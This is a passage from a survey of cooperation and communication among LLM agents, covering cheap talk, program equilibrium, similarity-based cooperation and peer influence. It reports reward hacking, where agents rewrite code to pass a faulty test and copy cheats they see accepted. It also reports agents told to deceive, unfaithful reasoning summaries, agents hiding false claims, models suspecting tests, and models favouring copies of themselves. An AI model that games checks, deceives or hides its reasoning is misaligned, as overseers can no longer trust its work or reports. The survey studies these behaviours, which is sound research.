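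In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) measured how bad such agreement can be. In their model, two agents with the same goal each observe part of a situation and send messages, and a third party acts on those messages. *CC* is the smallest number of bits needed for the best decision. Bedaywi and colleagues constructed cases in which the agents agree immediately on what to do but get a reward of only 2^(−*CC*/2), out of a maximum of 1. If *CC* is 10, the reward is 1/32.

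They also designed a method for finding better conversations. It runs in a manageable time, and the number of bits it uses does not depend on how many things each agent might observe. The number of bits can grow exponentially with *CC*, however, and they proved that this is largely unavoidable. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can always find an optimal conversation shorter than 2^(*CC* − 2) bits. When *CC* is 10, that limit is 256 bits, so agents with identical goals may have no practical way to find a ten-bit solution even though one exists.

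### How much a listener can believe

When goals differ, a listener may have to ignore most of what a channel could carry. Crawford and Sobel showed this in 1982 with a now-standard example. In a version for the cluster, a job needs anywhere from 0 to 100 minutes, with every length equally likely, and only the agent knows how long. The administrator wants to allot exactly the time the job needs, while the agent wants 5 minutes more. The conflict of interest, *b*, is this disagreement as a share of the whole range, or 0.05. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the time allotted and the time that side wanted.

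If the administrator believed exact figures, an agent that needed 40 minutes would ask for 45. The administrator would learn to subtract 5, and the agent would then add more. Exact figures therefore cannot be credible, although reports limited to three vague messages can be.

| Message | True need (minutes) | Allotment (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| "Short" | 0 to 13.3 | 6.7 |
| "Medium" | 13.3 to 46.7 | 30 |
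| "Long" | 46.7 to 100 | 73.3 |

An agent that needs 40 minutes would like 45. "Medium" leaves it 15 minutes short of that and "long" gives it 28 too many, so it does best to tell the truth. An agent on the first boundary needs 13.3 minutes and wants 18.3, which is equally far from 6.7 and 30. Every boundary has to balance in this way, which makes each range wider than the one below it by 4*b*, or 20 minutes here. Three ranges need 20 + 40 = 60 minutes of extra width, which fits into 100. Four would need 120. In general, *n* messages can be credible only if

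2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* < 1

When *b* is 0.25 or more, the agent wants at least 25 minutes more than its job needs, and only one message is possible. The administrator learns nothing from it and allots 50 minutes every time. To see why, suppose *b* is 0.25 and there were a separate message for the very shortest jobs. An agent whose job needs no time would want 25 minutes, which is as close to the 50 it would get by sending the other message as to the 0 it would get by being honest. Any agent with a slightly longer job would therefore lie.

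The three credible messages are still useful. They carry fewer than two bits, yet they reduce the administrator's typical error (the root mean square) from 29 minutes to 13. A channel with more capacity would add nothing, because the agent could not make finer distinctions believable. Three is the maximum number of credible messages, and there is always another equilibrium in which the administrator ignores the agent, so what the agent says makes no difference.

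### What one word can do

In a stag hunt, a speaker who wants to be understood may need only one word. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) reports a pilot study in which four language models chose between stag and hare for three rounds. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points; otherwise, stag hunters got nothing. Hare hunters always got 3. In some runs, each model could broadcast one non-binding word before choosing.

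| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with one word |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs from the same model family | 52.2% | 100% |

The payoffs help explain the jump. Hunting stag is worthwhile if an agent thinks there is at least a 30 percent chance that all three others will join. If they decide independently, each must be about 67 percent likely to join. A word such as "stag" only has to raise the listeners' expectations above that threshold. It can be credible because, as with Skyrms's payoffs, a hare hunter gains nothing by persuading the others to hunt stag. The pairs from the same family did fairly well without messages, perhaps because similar models tend to make the same choice.

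This success does not carry over to a prisoner's dilemma played once. In a stag hunt, a message can make the listener more confident that the others will cooperate, which can change its best choice. In the scheduling agents' game, an agent does one unit better by running immediately, however likely the other agent is to wait, so no message about the speaker's intentions can make waiting the better choice.

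Madmoun and Lahlou also let models talk in a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before the four players shared them. Talk raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent, but average payoffs fell from 184 tokens to 128. Players would have had 200 each if nobody had contributed or punished. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who announced they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

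When the multiplier was raised to 4, talk brought contributions to 100 percent. But at that multiplier, each of the four players got back exactly one token for every token they contributed. No agent could gain by free-riding, so there was no longer a social dilemma.

### Talk in repeated games

Talk increases cooperation in experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. For *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) recruited 234 people, most of whom played against GPT-5.2. Each game had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round. People cooperated in 49 percent of rounds without chat, 84 percent when they could chat once before the game, and 85 percent when they could chat before every round.

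This fits the theory, because repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In this experiment, each player got 30 a round for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 37 and its partner got nothing. Skyrms's two strategies are to cooperate until the other player defects and to always defect. Their expected totals over a whole game are as follows.

| | Partner plays Trigger | Partner plays Always Defect |
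|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 150 | 68 |
| **Always Defect** | 105 | 85 |

A player should choose Trigger if the partner is at least 27 percent likely to do so, and one chat can easily provide that much confidence. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation at least nine times out of ten and rarely defected first, so further chats could add little. They might matter more with a less reliable partner. Anwar and Georgalos note that an earlier experiment between people found extra cooperation when players could talk in every round.

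In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested whether talk makes agents more consistent. They ran 19,200 ten-round matches between copies of four small open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The games included a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game called Harmony, in which cooperating is always better. They described each game in six ways, such as a business or a social situation. Agents changed their action between rounds 18.9 percent of the time when they could exchange a sentence before each round, and 63.8 percent of the time when they could not. Play became significantly more stable in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and less stable in five, all of which involved social or team descriptions.

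Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also rose with messages, from 58.6 to 82.1 percent. This is weaker evidence of strategic agreement than it seems, because without messages two of the models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, mostly switched back and forth every round, even in Harmony, where they had no reason to. They stopped doing this when they could exchange messages, and Qwen's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 44 to 91 percent. The rate rose by only about 10 points in the other two models, Gemma 2 and Falcon 3.

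Lorè and colleagues replayed the same decisions with different text to test whether the content of the messages mattered. A real message from the partner reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points. Unrelated statements, such as that the sky is blue, reduced it by 7.4 points, but when the prompt presented those statements as the partner's message, switching increased by 8.2 points. Qwen therefore responded to what its partner said, but some of the reduction came from having more text in the prompt. In the other models, the latest message had either a small effect or no clearly stabilising effect.

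Lorè and colleagues measured whether agents stuck to an action, cooperative or not, so an agent that always defects counts as perfectly stable. Talk mostly stabilised cooperation in their experiments, but models strongly instructed to maximise their own payoff may respond differently. Huang and colleagues found that unenforced agreements helped models with a selfish instruction far less than models without one.

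### When news arrives late

Repetition supports cooperation only if agents find out about a defection soon enough to respond. Suppose the scheduling agents play Trigger, but news of a defection takes so long that punishment begins *k* rounds after it. The defector gets 3 instead of 2 in each of those *k* rounds, and 1 instead of 2 in every later one. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperation remains the better choice only when

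δ^*k* ≥ ½

With Skyrms's 60 percent chance of another round, cooperation is worthwhile if punishment starts in the round after a defection. If punishment starts one round later, defecting yields an expected total of 5.7, compared with 5 for cooperating. Agents that expect to meet for longer can tolerate more delay. With a 90 percent chance of another round, cooperation is still worthwhile if punishment starts as late as the sixth round after the defection.

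We would expect from this reasoning that longer delays always make cooperation harder, but they did not in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026). Two copies of GPT-5-mini or of Claude Sonnet 4 played a continuous prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and could change their action every second. Each change took between 0 and 20 seconds to take effect and become visible to the other player. The agents knew about the delay but could not send messages, so the experiment tested the effect of seeing each other's actions late. Each agent's only goal was to maximise its own reward.

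Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. The rate of mutual defection hardly changed. When mutual cooperation fell, there were more periods in which one agent defected while the other cooperated.

Nishimoto and colleagues explain the fall much as the formula does. An agent that defects faces retaliation at once if there is no delay, but a delay of 5 seconds lets it exploit its partner for at least that long. One agent noticed that its partner had not retaliated, took this as a sign of patience and defected again. Nishimoto and colleagues argue that both agents have this incentive to defect at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, so chains of exploitation and counter-exploitation start easily.

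The researchers attribute the recovery to slower retaliation. They had given both agents an agreeable personality, so the agents often returned to cooperation soon after defecting. With a long delay, retaliation came so late that fewer chains of exploitation developed, even though defecting was more tempting. A simple simulation reproduced the pattern. Its agents usually copied their partner's last move but sometimes defected, and they defected more often when the delay was longer. The explanation could therefore account for the results, but others might too.

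The length of the game may be one reason cooperation recovers at longer delays. With a 20-second delay, a defection at the start takes effect after 20 seconds, the retaliation after 40, and any reply to that only when the game ends at 60. With a 5-second delay, there is time for twelve such steps. In a longer game, cooperation might not recover. The researchers also ran only ten games for each delay, with a single combination of personality traits, so the recovery is less certain than the initial fall.

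### Fewer and shorter messages

*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) restricted messages directly. In one of its tasks, three agents repeatedly chose between a private investment, which reliably doubled their money, and a group investment, which returned more in total but was shared equally. In the restricted version, an agent had to take at least five actions between messages. Some agents had only a basic persona, while others also had instructions based on theories of collaboration, such as to track what their teammates knew. The table shows the percentage of investments that went to the group.

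| Model | Basic persona, normal messages | Basic persona, restricted | With theory, normal messages | With theory, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 61.2 | 0 | 82.9 | 5 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0 | 0 | 56.8 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 83.1 | 6.7 |

Chen and colleagues write that cooperation dropped in all four models, but their figures are more mixed. In three of the eight cases, cooperation started above 60 percent and then collapsed. It rose in one case and was at or close to zero from the start in the other four. GPT-5.5 hardly cooperated even when it could talk freely, so a shortage of messages was not the main reason for its low cooperation.

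More communication can even help agents settle on defection. In one failed run, the agents understood each other well and confirmed that they would all invest privately, because they thought the guaranteed return was too good to risk. The game also paid a bonus to the highest earner in each round, which gave them another reason not to invest in the group.

Shorter messages did not clearly hurt agents whose interests were aligned. In another task, one agent guided another along a route on a map, and one version limited messages to six words. Under this limit, accuracy rose in five of the eight cases and fell in three. Several pairs made up for the limit by sending more messages.

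### What agreements, norms and prosocial reward need

Agents that make an agreement do most of their communicating at the start. Enforcement makes their promises believable, which cheap talk cannot do in a prisoner's dilemma, and makes delay matter less. A scheduling agent that must pay 1.5 for running its jobs in the daytime has a reason to wait until night even if the bill arrives a month later, as long as it cannot leave before paying. The amount agents have to communicate is a more serious problem. A contract with separate terms for every combination of ten yes-or-no circumstances needs 1,024 clauses. A mediator requires much less communication, because once it has published its plan, each agent only has to say whether it will delegate. But whoever writes the plan or contract still needs to know the agents' payoffs, and enforcing the terms does not make agents report them honestly.

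Norms require less explicit communication but faster and wider observation. An agent that follows a norm of waiting until night does not have to describe its preferences or negotiate with each of its peers. However, it must learn the norm, and its peers must see breaches in time to respond. Delays do the most harm among agents that interact only briefly, since an offender may leave before anyone refuses it a favour. A shared public record can shorten the delay without requiring every pair of agents to communicate. If the norm allows exceptions for urgent jobs, agents must again decide whether to believe what others report, in this case that a job is urgent.

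A prosocial agent needs no promise or threat to make it cooperate, so it can act well even if its peers will never find out. But it needs current information about how its choice will affect them. If it can see that the other group has no work today, nobody needs to tell it. If it has to ask, it may need the full list of bundles that Nisan and Segal describe, and it may be unable to believe the answers. In Crawford and Sobel's example, the administrator wants only to give each job the time it needs, but it still learns nothing from the agent when the agent wants 25 minutes more than the job needs.

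Prosocial reward improves communication most when it changes the speaker's goals. If that agent gave the administrator's loss as much weight as its own, it would want only 12.5 minutes more than its job needed. It could then credibly send two messages instead of one: "short" for jobs of up to 25 minutes and "long" for longer jobs. The administrator would need some reason to think the agent had this goal, since a selfish agent would also claim to have it.

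## Whether agents need to see inside one another

If an administrator could look inside a scheduling agent and see its goals, it would not have to take the agent's word for how long a job needs. Two agents that could look inside each other might also not need an enforcer. Each could check whether the other was going to wait until night, and wait only if it was. This conditional commitment would solve a prisoner's dilemma without a contract, a record of past conduct or concern for the other group.

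Seeing inside one another suits AI agents better than people, because others can copy a program, read it and run it in advance. But an LLM agent is much harder to read than a short program, and someone has to guarantee that the code an agent shows is the code it runs.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyses games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. A shared computer runs the programs, and each program can read the others' text. The scheduling agents could both submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, wait. Otherwise, run at once."

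Both agents then wait and get 2. If one of them submits anything else, even a program that waits, the other runs its jobs immediately, so the agent that deviated gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, so this is a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium among agents whose programs can read one another's code. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can support any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Repetition can support cooperation in a similar way, but here the agents play only once.

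The weakness of this approach is that the programs must be identical. If one developer adds a comment or renames a variable, both programs still follow the same rule, but the comparison fails, both agents run their jobs at once and each gets 1. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this could easily happen if people in different communities each wrote their own version. To avoid this, strangers would have to agree on an exact text beforehand.

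Programs could instead examine what other programs do. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Let S be "both programs cooperate". If S had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove S, and both programs cooperate. However, Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

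### Simulating the other program

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed simulating the other program instead of proving something about it. If both programs always did this, neither would finish, because each simulation would start another. His program therefore cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response.

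If both scheduling agents submit this program with an ε of 0.1, every program in the chain of simulations has a one-in-ten chance of waiting without running another simulation, which ends the chain. The chain is therefore certain to end, after ten runs on average. The last program always waits, and each program above it copies that choice, so both agents always wait.

An agent that always runs its jobs at once gets 3 if the other program waits outright and 1 if it copies the defection. Its average payoff is

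3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε

A program that always defects gets 1 + 2ε, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating as long as ε is below one half. A program that cooperates with probability *p* gets 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*, so below that limit it does best by always cooperating. The limit depends on the payoffs. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), where mutual cooperation yields 3 and a lone defector gets 4, the limit is two thirds.

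With an ε of 0.1, the agent on the left gets the following average payoffs.

| | Other simulates and copies | Other always runs at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent simulates and copies** | 2 | 0.9 |
| **Agent always runs at once** | 1.2 | 1 |

Like repetition, simulation turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but an agent needs little trust to cooperate, because simulating is the better choice whenever the chance that the other agent also simulates is greater than one in nine. A smaller ε lowers this threshold and reduces how much the agent loses to defectors, but it makes the chain longer. With an ε of 0.01, the chain takes 100 runs on average, which would be slow and expensive if every run used a large language model.

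Simulation also makes it less important that developers agree on a method. Oesterheld proved that his program cooperates with several proof-based ones, while the program that compares texts cooperates with none of them. However, his program also cooperates with a program that waits unconditionally, even though his could get 3 by defecting. One of Barasz and colleagues' programs exploits such partners.

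Simulation becomes harder with three or more players. With three, each program has two others to simulate, and if ε is 0.1, each simulation starts an average of 1.8 more, so the process may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which each program uses to work out how many rounds to simulate. Their programs can then support any reachable outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without the shared numbers, simulation cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's method can.

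### Language models reading code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models understand this kind of code. They showed 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma to 12 models and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and still right 84 percent of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The question was narrow, since a program that starts to defect in the eleventh round would count as cooperative.

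The researchers then had agents running on Kimi-K2 write programs that played each other in two games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, two players collect coloured coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour. Each match lasted ten rounds, after which each agent could read the other's program and write a new one for the next match. Programs could also read their opponent's current code during play. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped.

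The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the honest agents lost only moderately to the other two types. But honesty did not reliably spread in a simulation where successful types became more common. Agents told only to maximise their payoff took over the population in the coin game, while in the prisoner's dilemma the population could end up either all honest or all deceptive.

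Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less in later ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents came to prefer simple rules such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. These rules don't require access to the opponent's code, so repeated play may explain much of the cooperation. The study supports the claim that language models can read strategic code more strongly than it supports the claim that reading it makes them cooperate.

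### Strategies in plain language

Reading code worked badly in a 2013 tournament, where the three most successful programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used short written strategies instead of code. In the game, one player holds 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps them all, depending on the recipient's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the first player's strategy required. Each of nine strategies played against every strategy, including itself, in both roles. Each additional unit adds less to a player's payoff, so sharing lowers the giver's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43.

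| Strategy | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Share if the recipient would share with me | 59.1 |
| Share with cooperators, except those that always share | 59.0 |
| Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Always share | 48.1 |
| Always take | 40.4 |

The other four strategies, which also set conditions on sharing, scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Always sharing did badly because four of the nine strategies took everything from it. The second and third strategies in the table both rewarded cooperation, but they took from each other because the second punishes unconditional sharers and the third protects them. This happened even though they read each other correctly.

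Writing strategies in plain language avoids the fragility of comparing texts. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeated the original judge's 81 decisions, they agreed with it on 79 and 78, respectively. But the judge sometimes had to choose between equally consistent readings. For example, if two agents each share only if the other would, they could both share or both take without breaking the rule, and the judge chose sharing. The judge also carried out the strategies, so no agent could publish one strategy and follow another.

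### Cooperation from known similarity

Agents might not need to inspect each other closely if they know they tend to decide alike. Evidential decision theory supports cooperation between such agents, while causal decision theory supports defection even then.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, express similarity as the chance *b* that if one agent changes its choice, the other makes the same change. Suppose both scheduling agents plan to wait. If one switches to running at once, it gains 1 but expects to lose 2*b*, because the other may switch too. Waiting is therefore stable if *b* is at least one half. This agrees with the earlier threshold of three quarters for two similar agents, which included choices that match by chance. If two agents decide together half the time and each toss a coin the other half, their choices will match three quarters of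 the time.

The researchers told nine models that they were playing a single prisoner's dilemma and gave them a similarity score between 0 and 100 percent. Six models always defected at 0, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, GPT-4o chose roughly at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent but never at 100. In their written reasoning, models mostly presented cooperation as the best choice for themselves and rarely mentioned the other player's welfare.

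In a second test, the researchers told five models that the score came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, expert-level exam questions, similar prisoner's dilemmas, and random coin tosses or die rolls. The source made little difference, which suggests that many models did not take into account what the score meant. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised the random sources as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score was 100 percent. Someone could therefore get agents to cooperate with a stranger by showing the agents an arbitrary number.

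Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models, based either on how often their answers agreed or on each model's judgment of how similar the other was. When judging, each model saw the other's answers and reasoning but not its own answers. The table shows the average payoff when the models then played each other, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2.

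| Source of the score | Score from agreement | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-theory problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Expert-level exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models gave very different answers to the exam questions but still judged one another to be similar. These judgements are therefore poor evidence that the models decide in similar ways.

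### Copies, shared goals and similar reasoning

Agents running on the same model may also cooperate because they care about their copies or because they share a goal. An agent that cares about its copies should help them even when their goals conflict with its own, while one that helps because of a shared goal should stop when their goals diverge. Two scheduling agents could be copies and still serve rival groups, so a shared model would not give them shared goals. To cooperate, they would need to care about each other or expect to reason alike.

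Perrault and Wilder (2026) designed experiments to distinguish between these explanations in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. Each agent had a balance of credits, paid 10 credits a round to keep running, and was shut down if its balance fell below zero. It chose between work packages that earned different amounts for itself and for another agent. The prompt described the other agent in various ways.

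Two of the descriptions were of an agent with the same entire context and differed only in whether they called it a "continuation" or a "fork". GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown so that its continuation could receive 10,000 credits, but hardly ever did so for a fork. The other agent's goals and likely behaviour were the same in both cases, so the difference suggests that the model cared directly about agents that sounded close to itself. Shared goals and reputation also seem to have mattered, since the model valued credits for a model with similar goals as highly as its own and became more generous when future partners would see its choices.

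To test for similar reasoning, Perrault and Wilder told agents that the evaluation would run many times and measure a model's average credits. An agent that expected its copies to decide as it did would then have more reason to help them. But GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative. Only Claude Fable 5.1 showed signs of this reasoning. It had been generous to almost everyone, but now began to favour its copies. Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing can greatly change how current models behave, so the results may not carry over to other settings.

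### What there is to inspect

Tennenholtz's programs consist entirely of their text, but an LLM agent has several layers that a partner might want to see. The deepest is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Comparing two sets of weights is simple for anyone who has both, but agents with the same weights can still behave differently. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy would also need the same numerical precision, supporting software and instructions.

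A partner could run the weights without understanding them, as Oesterheld's program does. It would also need the agent's prompt, memory and tools, and the agent would have to behave in the simulation as it does in real interactions, which is not guaranteed. In Perrault and Wilder's standard setting, GLM 5.3 mentioned in 19 percent of its responses that the situation was or might be a test or simulation, compared with 4 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. The models may have suspected a test more often than this, since a model can do so without mentioning it. If a model cooperates more when it suspects a test, simulating it would make it look more trustworthy than it is.

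Activations are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. They are more directly involved in the decision than a later explanation is, but someone has to work out what they represent. A partner would also need access to them while the agent was running, which competing developers are unlikely to allow.

Written reasoning is much easier to read, but it may not be faithful, meaning it may leave out what actually led to the choice. Perrault and Wilder tested this by changing something that affected a model's choices, such as whether its actions were public, and checking whether the reasoning mentioned it. With GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning they could read, most of the change in behaviour came from responses that gave the corresponding motive. In one exception, GLM treated a partner that spent its credits on video games differently when assigning tasks, but its reasoning did not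 clearly attribute this to the video games.

The developers of the two closed models release only summaries of the models' reasoning. Claude Fable 5.1's summaries reflected most of the changes in its behaviour, while GPT-5.6 Sol's understated several and left some out almost entirely. An incomplete summary doesn't show whether the full reasoning was unfaithful, but a partner would probably see only the summary. In the workplace simulation by Taraz and colleagues, only about half of the agents that made false claims admitted it in their written reasoning.

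Written reasoning may also become less reliable if partners act on it. An agent that gains by appearing cooperative would then have a reason to write cooperative-sounding thoughts, making its reasoning another form of cheap talk. A stated strategy has the same problem unless something forces the agent to follow it, as the judge did in Glass's game.

### The costs of being readable

An agent's instructions often include information its user would want to keep private. Suppose a buyer's agent is told to pay up to 5 for a daytime slot that is worth 2 to the seller. If the seller can read those instructions, it can ask for 4.9 and keep almost all the gain from the trade. If both sides could see each other's values, they would no longer miss worthwhile trades because they didn't know about them, but the side that revealed more would probably get a worse price.

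Others can also plan against an agent they can read. If a prosocial agent waits no matter what its partner does, a selfish agent that reads it would learn that defecting is safe. A conditional strategy reduces this risk, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive agents often looked for weaknesses in the programs they had just read.

The most basic difficulty is that an agent can show one program and run another. Tennenholtz avoids this by assuming that a shared computer runs the submitted code, and he adds that a separate authority may carry out the chosen actions. The scheduling agents would therefore have to trust whoever runs their programs and whoever controls the job queue. A chip that certifies which program it has loaded could help, but the agents would then have to trust its maker. Program equilibrium removes the need for someone to collect payments, but someone must still guarantee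 that the submitted code runs and that its decision takes effect.

### Why contracts can do without inspection

Advocates of contracts can reply that an enforcer only needs to verify what an agent did, not its weights, reasoning or motives. Contracts also don't require agents to be alike. In *CoopEval*, contracts recovered about 80 percent of the possible gain. Kundu and colleagues recovered about 72 percent with the best similarity scores based on agreement between answers. They call the comparison rough because the models differed and their own figure covers only the prisoner's dilemma.

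Inspection is more useful when actions leave no evidence. An enforcer that cannot see whether an agent packed its jobs tightly might still be able to check the program that packs them. Inspection could also help prosocial agents recognise one another, as Huang and colleagues propose. Some methods of peer reward, such as the main version of Learning to Incentivize Others, need even more access.

Agents may be able to get much of the benefit without exposing themselves, by submitting a short program that acts on their behalf. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents did this, so their opponents read the programs and not the model that wrote them. A mediator with a published plan works similarly. On the cluster, the operator could run a few lines of code that make each group's jobs wait if the other group's do, and neither group would have to reveal its model or prompt.

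## What peers' example and approval teach agents

Agents that cannot read one another's code can still see what their peers do and praise. Norms depend on agents learning from example, and peer reward depends on agents learning from approval. Example and approval can both spread good conduct, but an agent that copies its peers or tries to please them may pick up whatever behavior is common or popular, even if none of them means to mislead it.

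### One accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether a peer's example can lead agents to break an explicit rule. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Each agent got a programming problem and a set of visible tests. One test had a wrong answer written into it, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer whenever that test ran.

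Vaid preregistered 17 experiments and ran them with 20,111 agents, about four fifths of them on GPT-5.6 Luna. Among Luna agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of members' code, 94 percent cheated when the record included a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", compared with 4 percent when it included only honest work.

The jump from 7 to 94 percent overstates the effect of peers' example, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent cheat. In a fairer comparison, Vaid planted between zero and three accepted cheats in the record.

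| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example accounted for most of the increase in all three models. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted completely, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may not do the same. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

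### Permission and method

An agent that sees an accepted cheat can learn both that the system tolerates cheating and how to do it. Vaid separated the two by showing agents the same code with different labels. When the code was labelled "accepted", 96 percent of GPT-5.6 Luna agents copied the cheat. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68 percent still copied it.

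Rejecting a cheat from the start also gave limited protection. An agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code fails. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Then 172 agents each saw one of these cheats, nearly always labeled "rejected", and 59 of them cheated.

The effect carried over to new work within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent of agents cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent, so most of the effect did not pass through the notes.

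### Networks and warnings

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

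Cheating spread here from a single agent, probably because it worked and honest code did not. Majority-following alone does not explain this, since conformist copying should make a behaviour rarer when most neighbours avoid it. In a separate experiment, agents that saw six honest teammates fail cheated 14 percent of the time, while agents with an empty record never did. The spread also depended on the task, since no agent cheated in the networks that worked on a second problem.

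Warnings reduced cheating a good deal if they came early. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning. That fell to 12 of 80 after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 of 80 after two warnings. In the networks, the final share of cheaters was 12 percent with warnings and 30 percent without. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 percent when the same warning was about an unlabelled cheat. A warning placed in the record, above an honest agent's code, made no clear difference.

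Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that agents could pass only by cheating. Most real tasks can be done honestly, so first cheats may be rarer in them and less useful to copy. But 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round of the live teams, before anyone had an example to follow, though all had read that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests.

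### Following the crowd

Peers' example can also mislead agents when nobody breaks a rule. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people could see how often others had downloaded unfamiliar songs. The study used 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

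For each model, one population chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations. Sixteen other populations saw a running count for each song, and in half of these the titles also appeared in order of popularity. The researchers then compared each song's share of recommendations under influence, *p*, with its share among independent agents, *q*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

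*D* is zero if the shares are the same. Suppose independent agents like two songs equally. If seeing the counts shifts the shares to 60 and 40 percent, *D* is 0.02, and if it shifts them to 80 and 20, *D* is 0.19.

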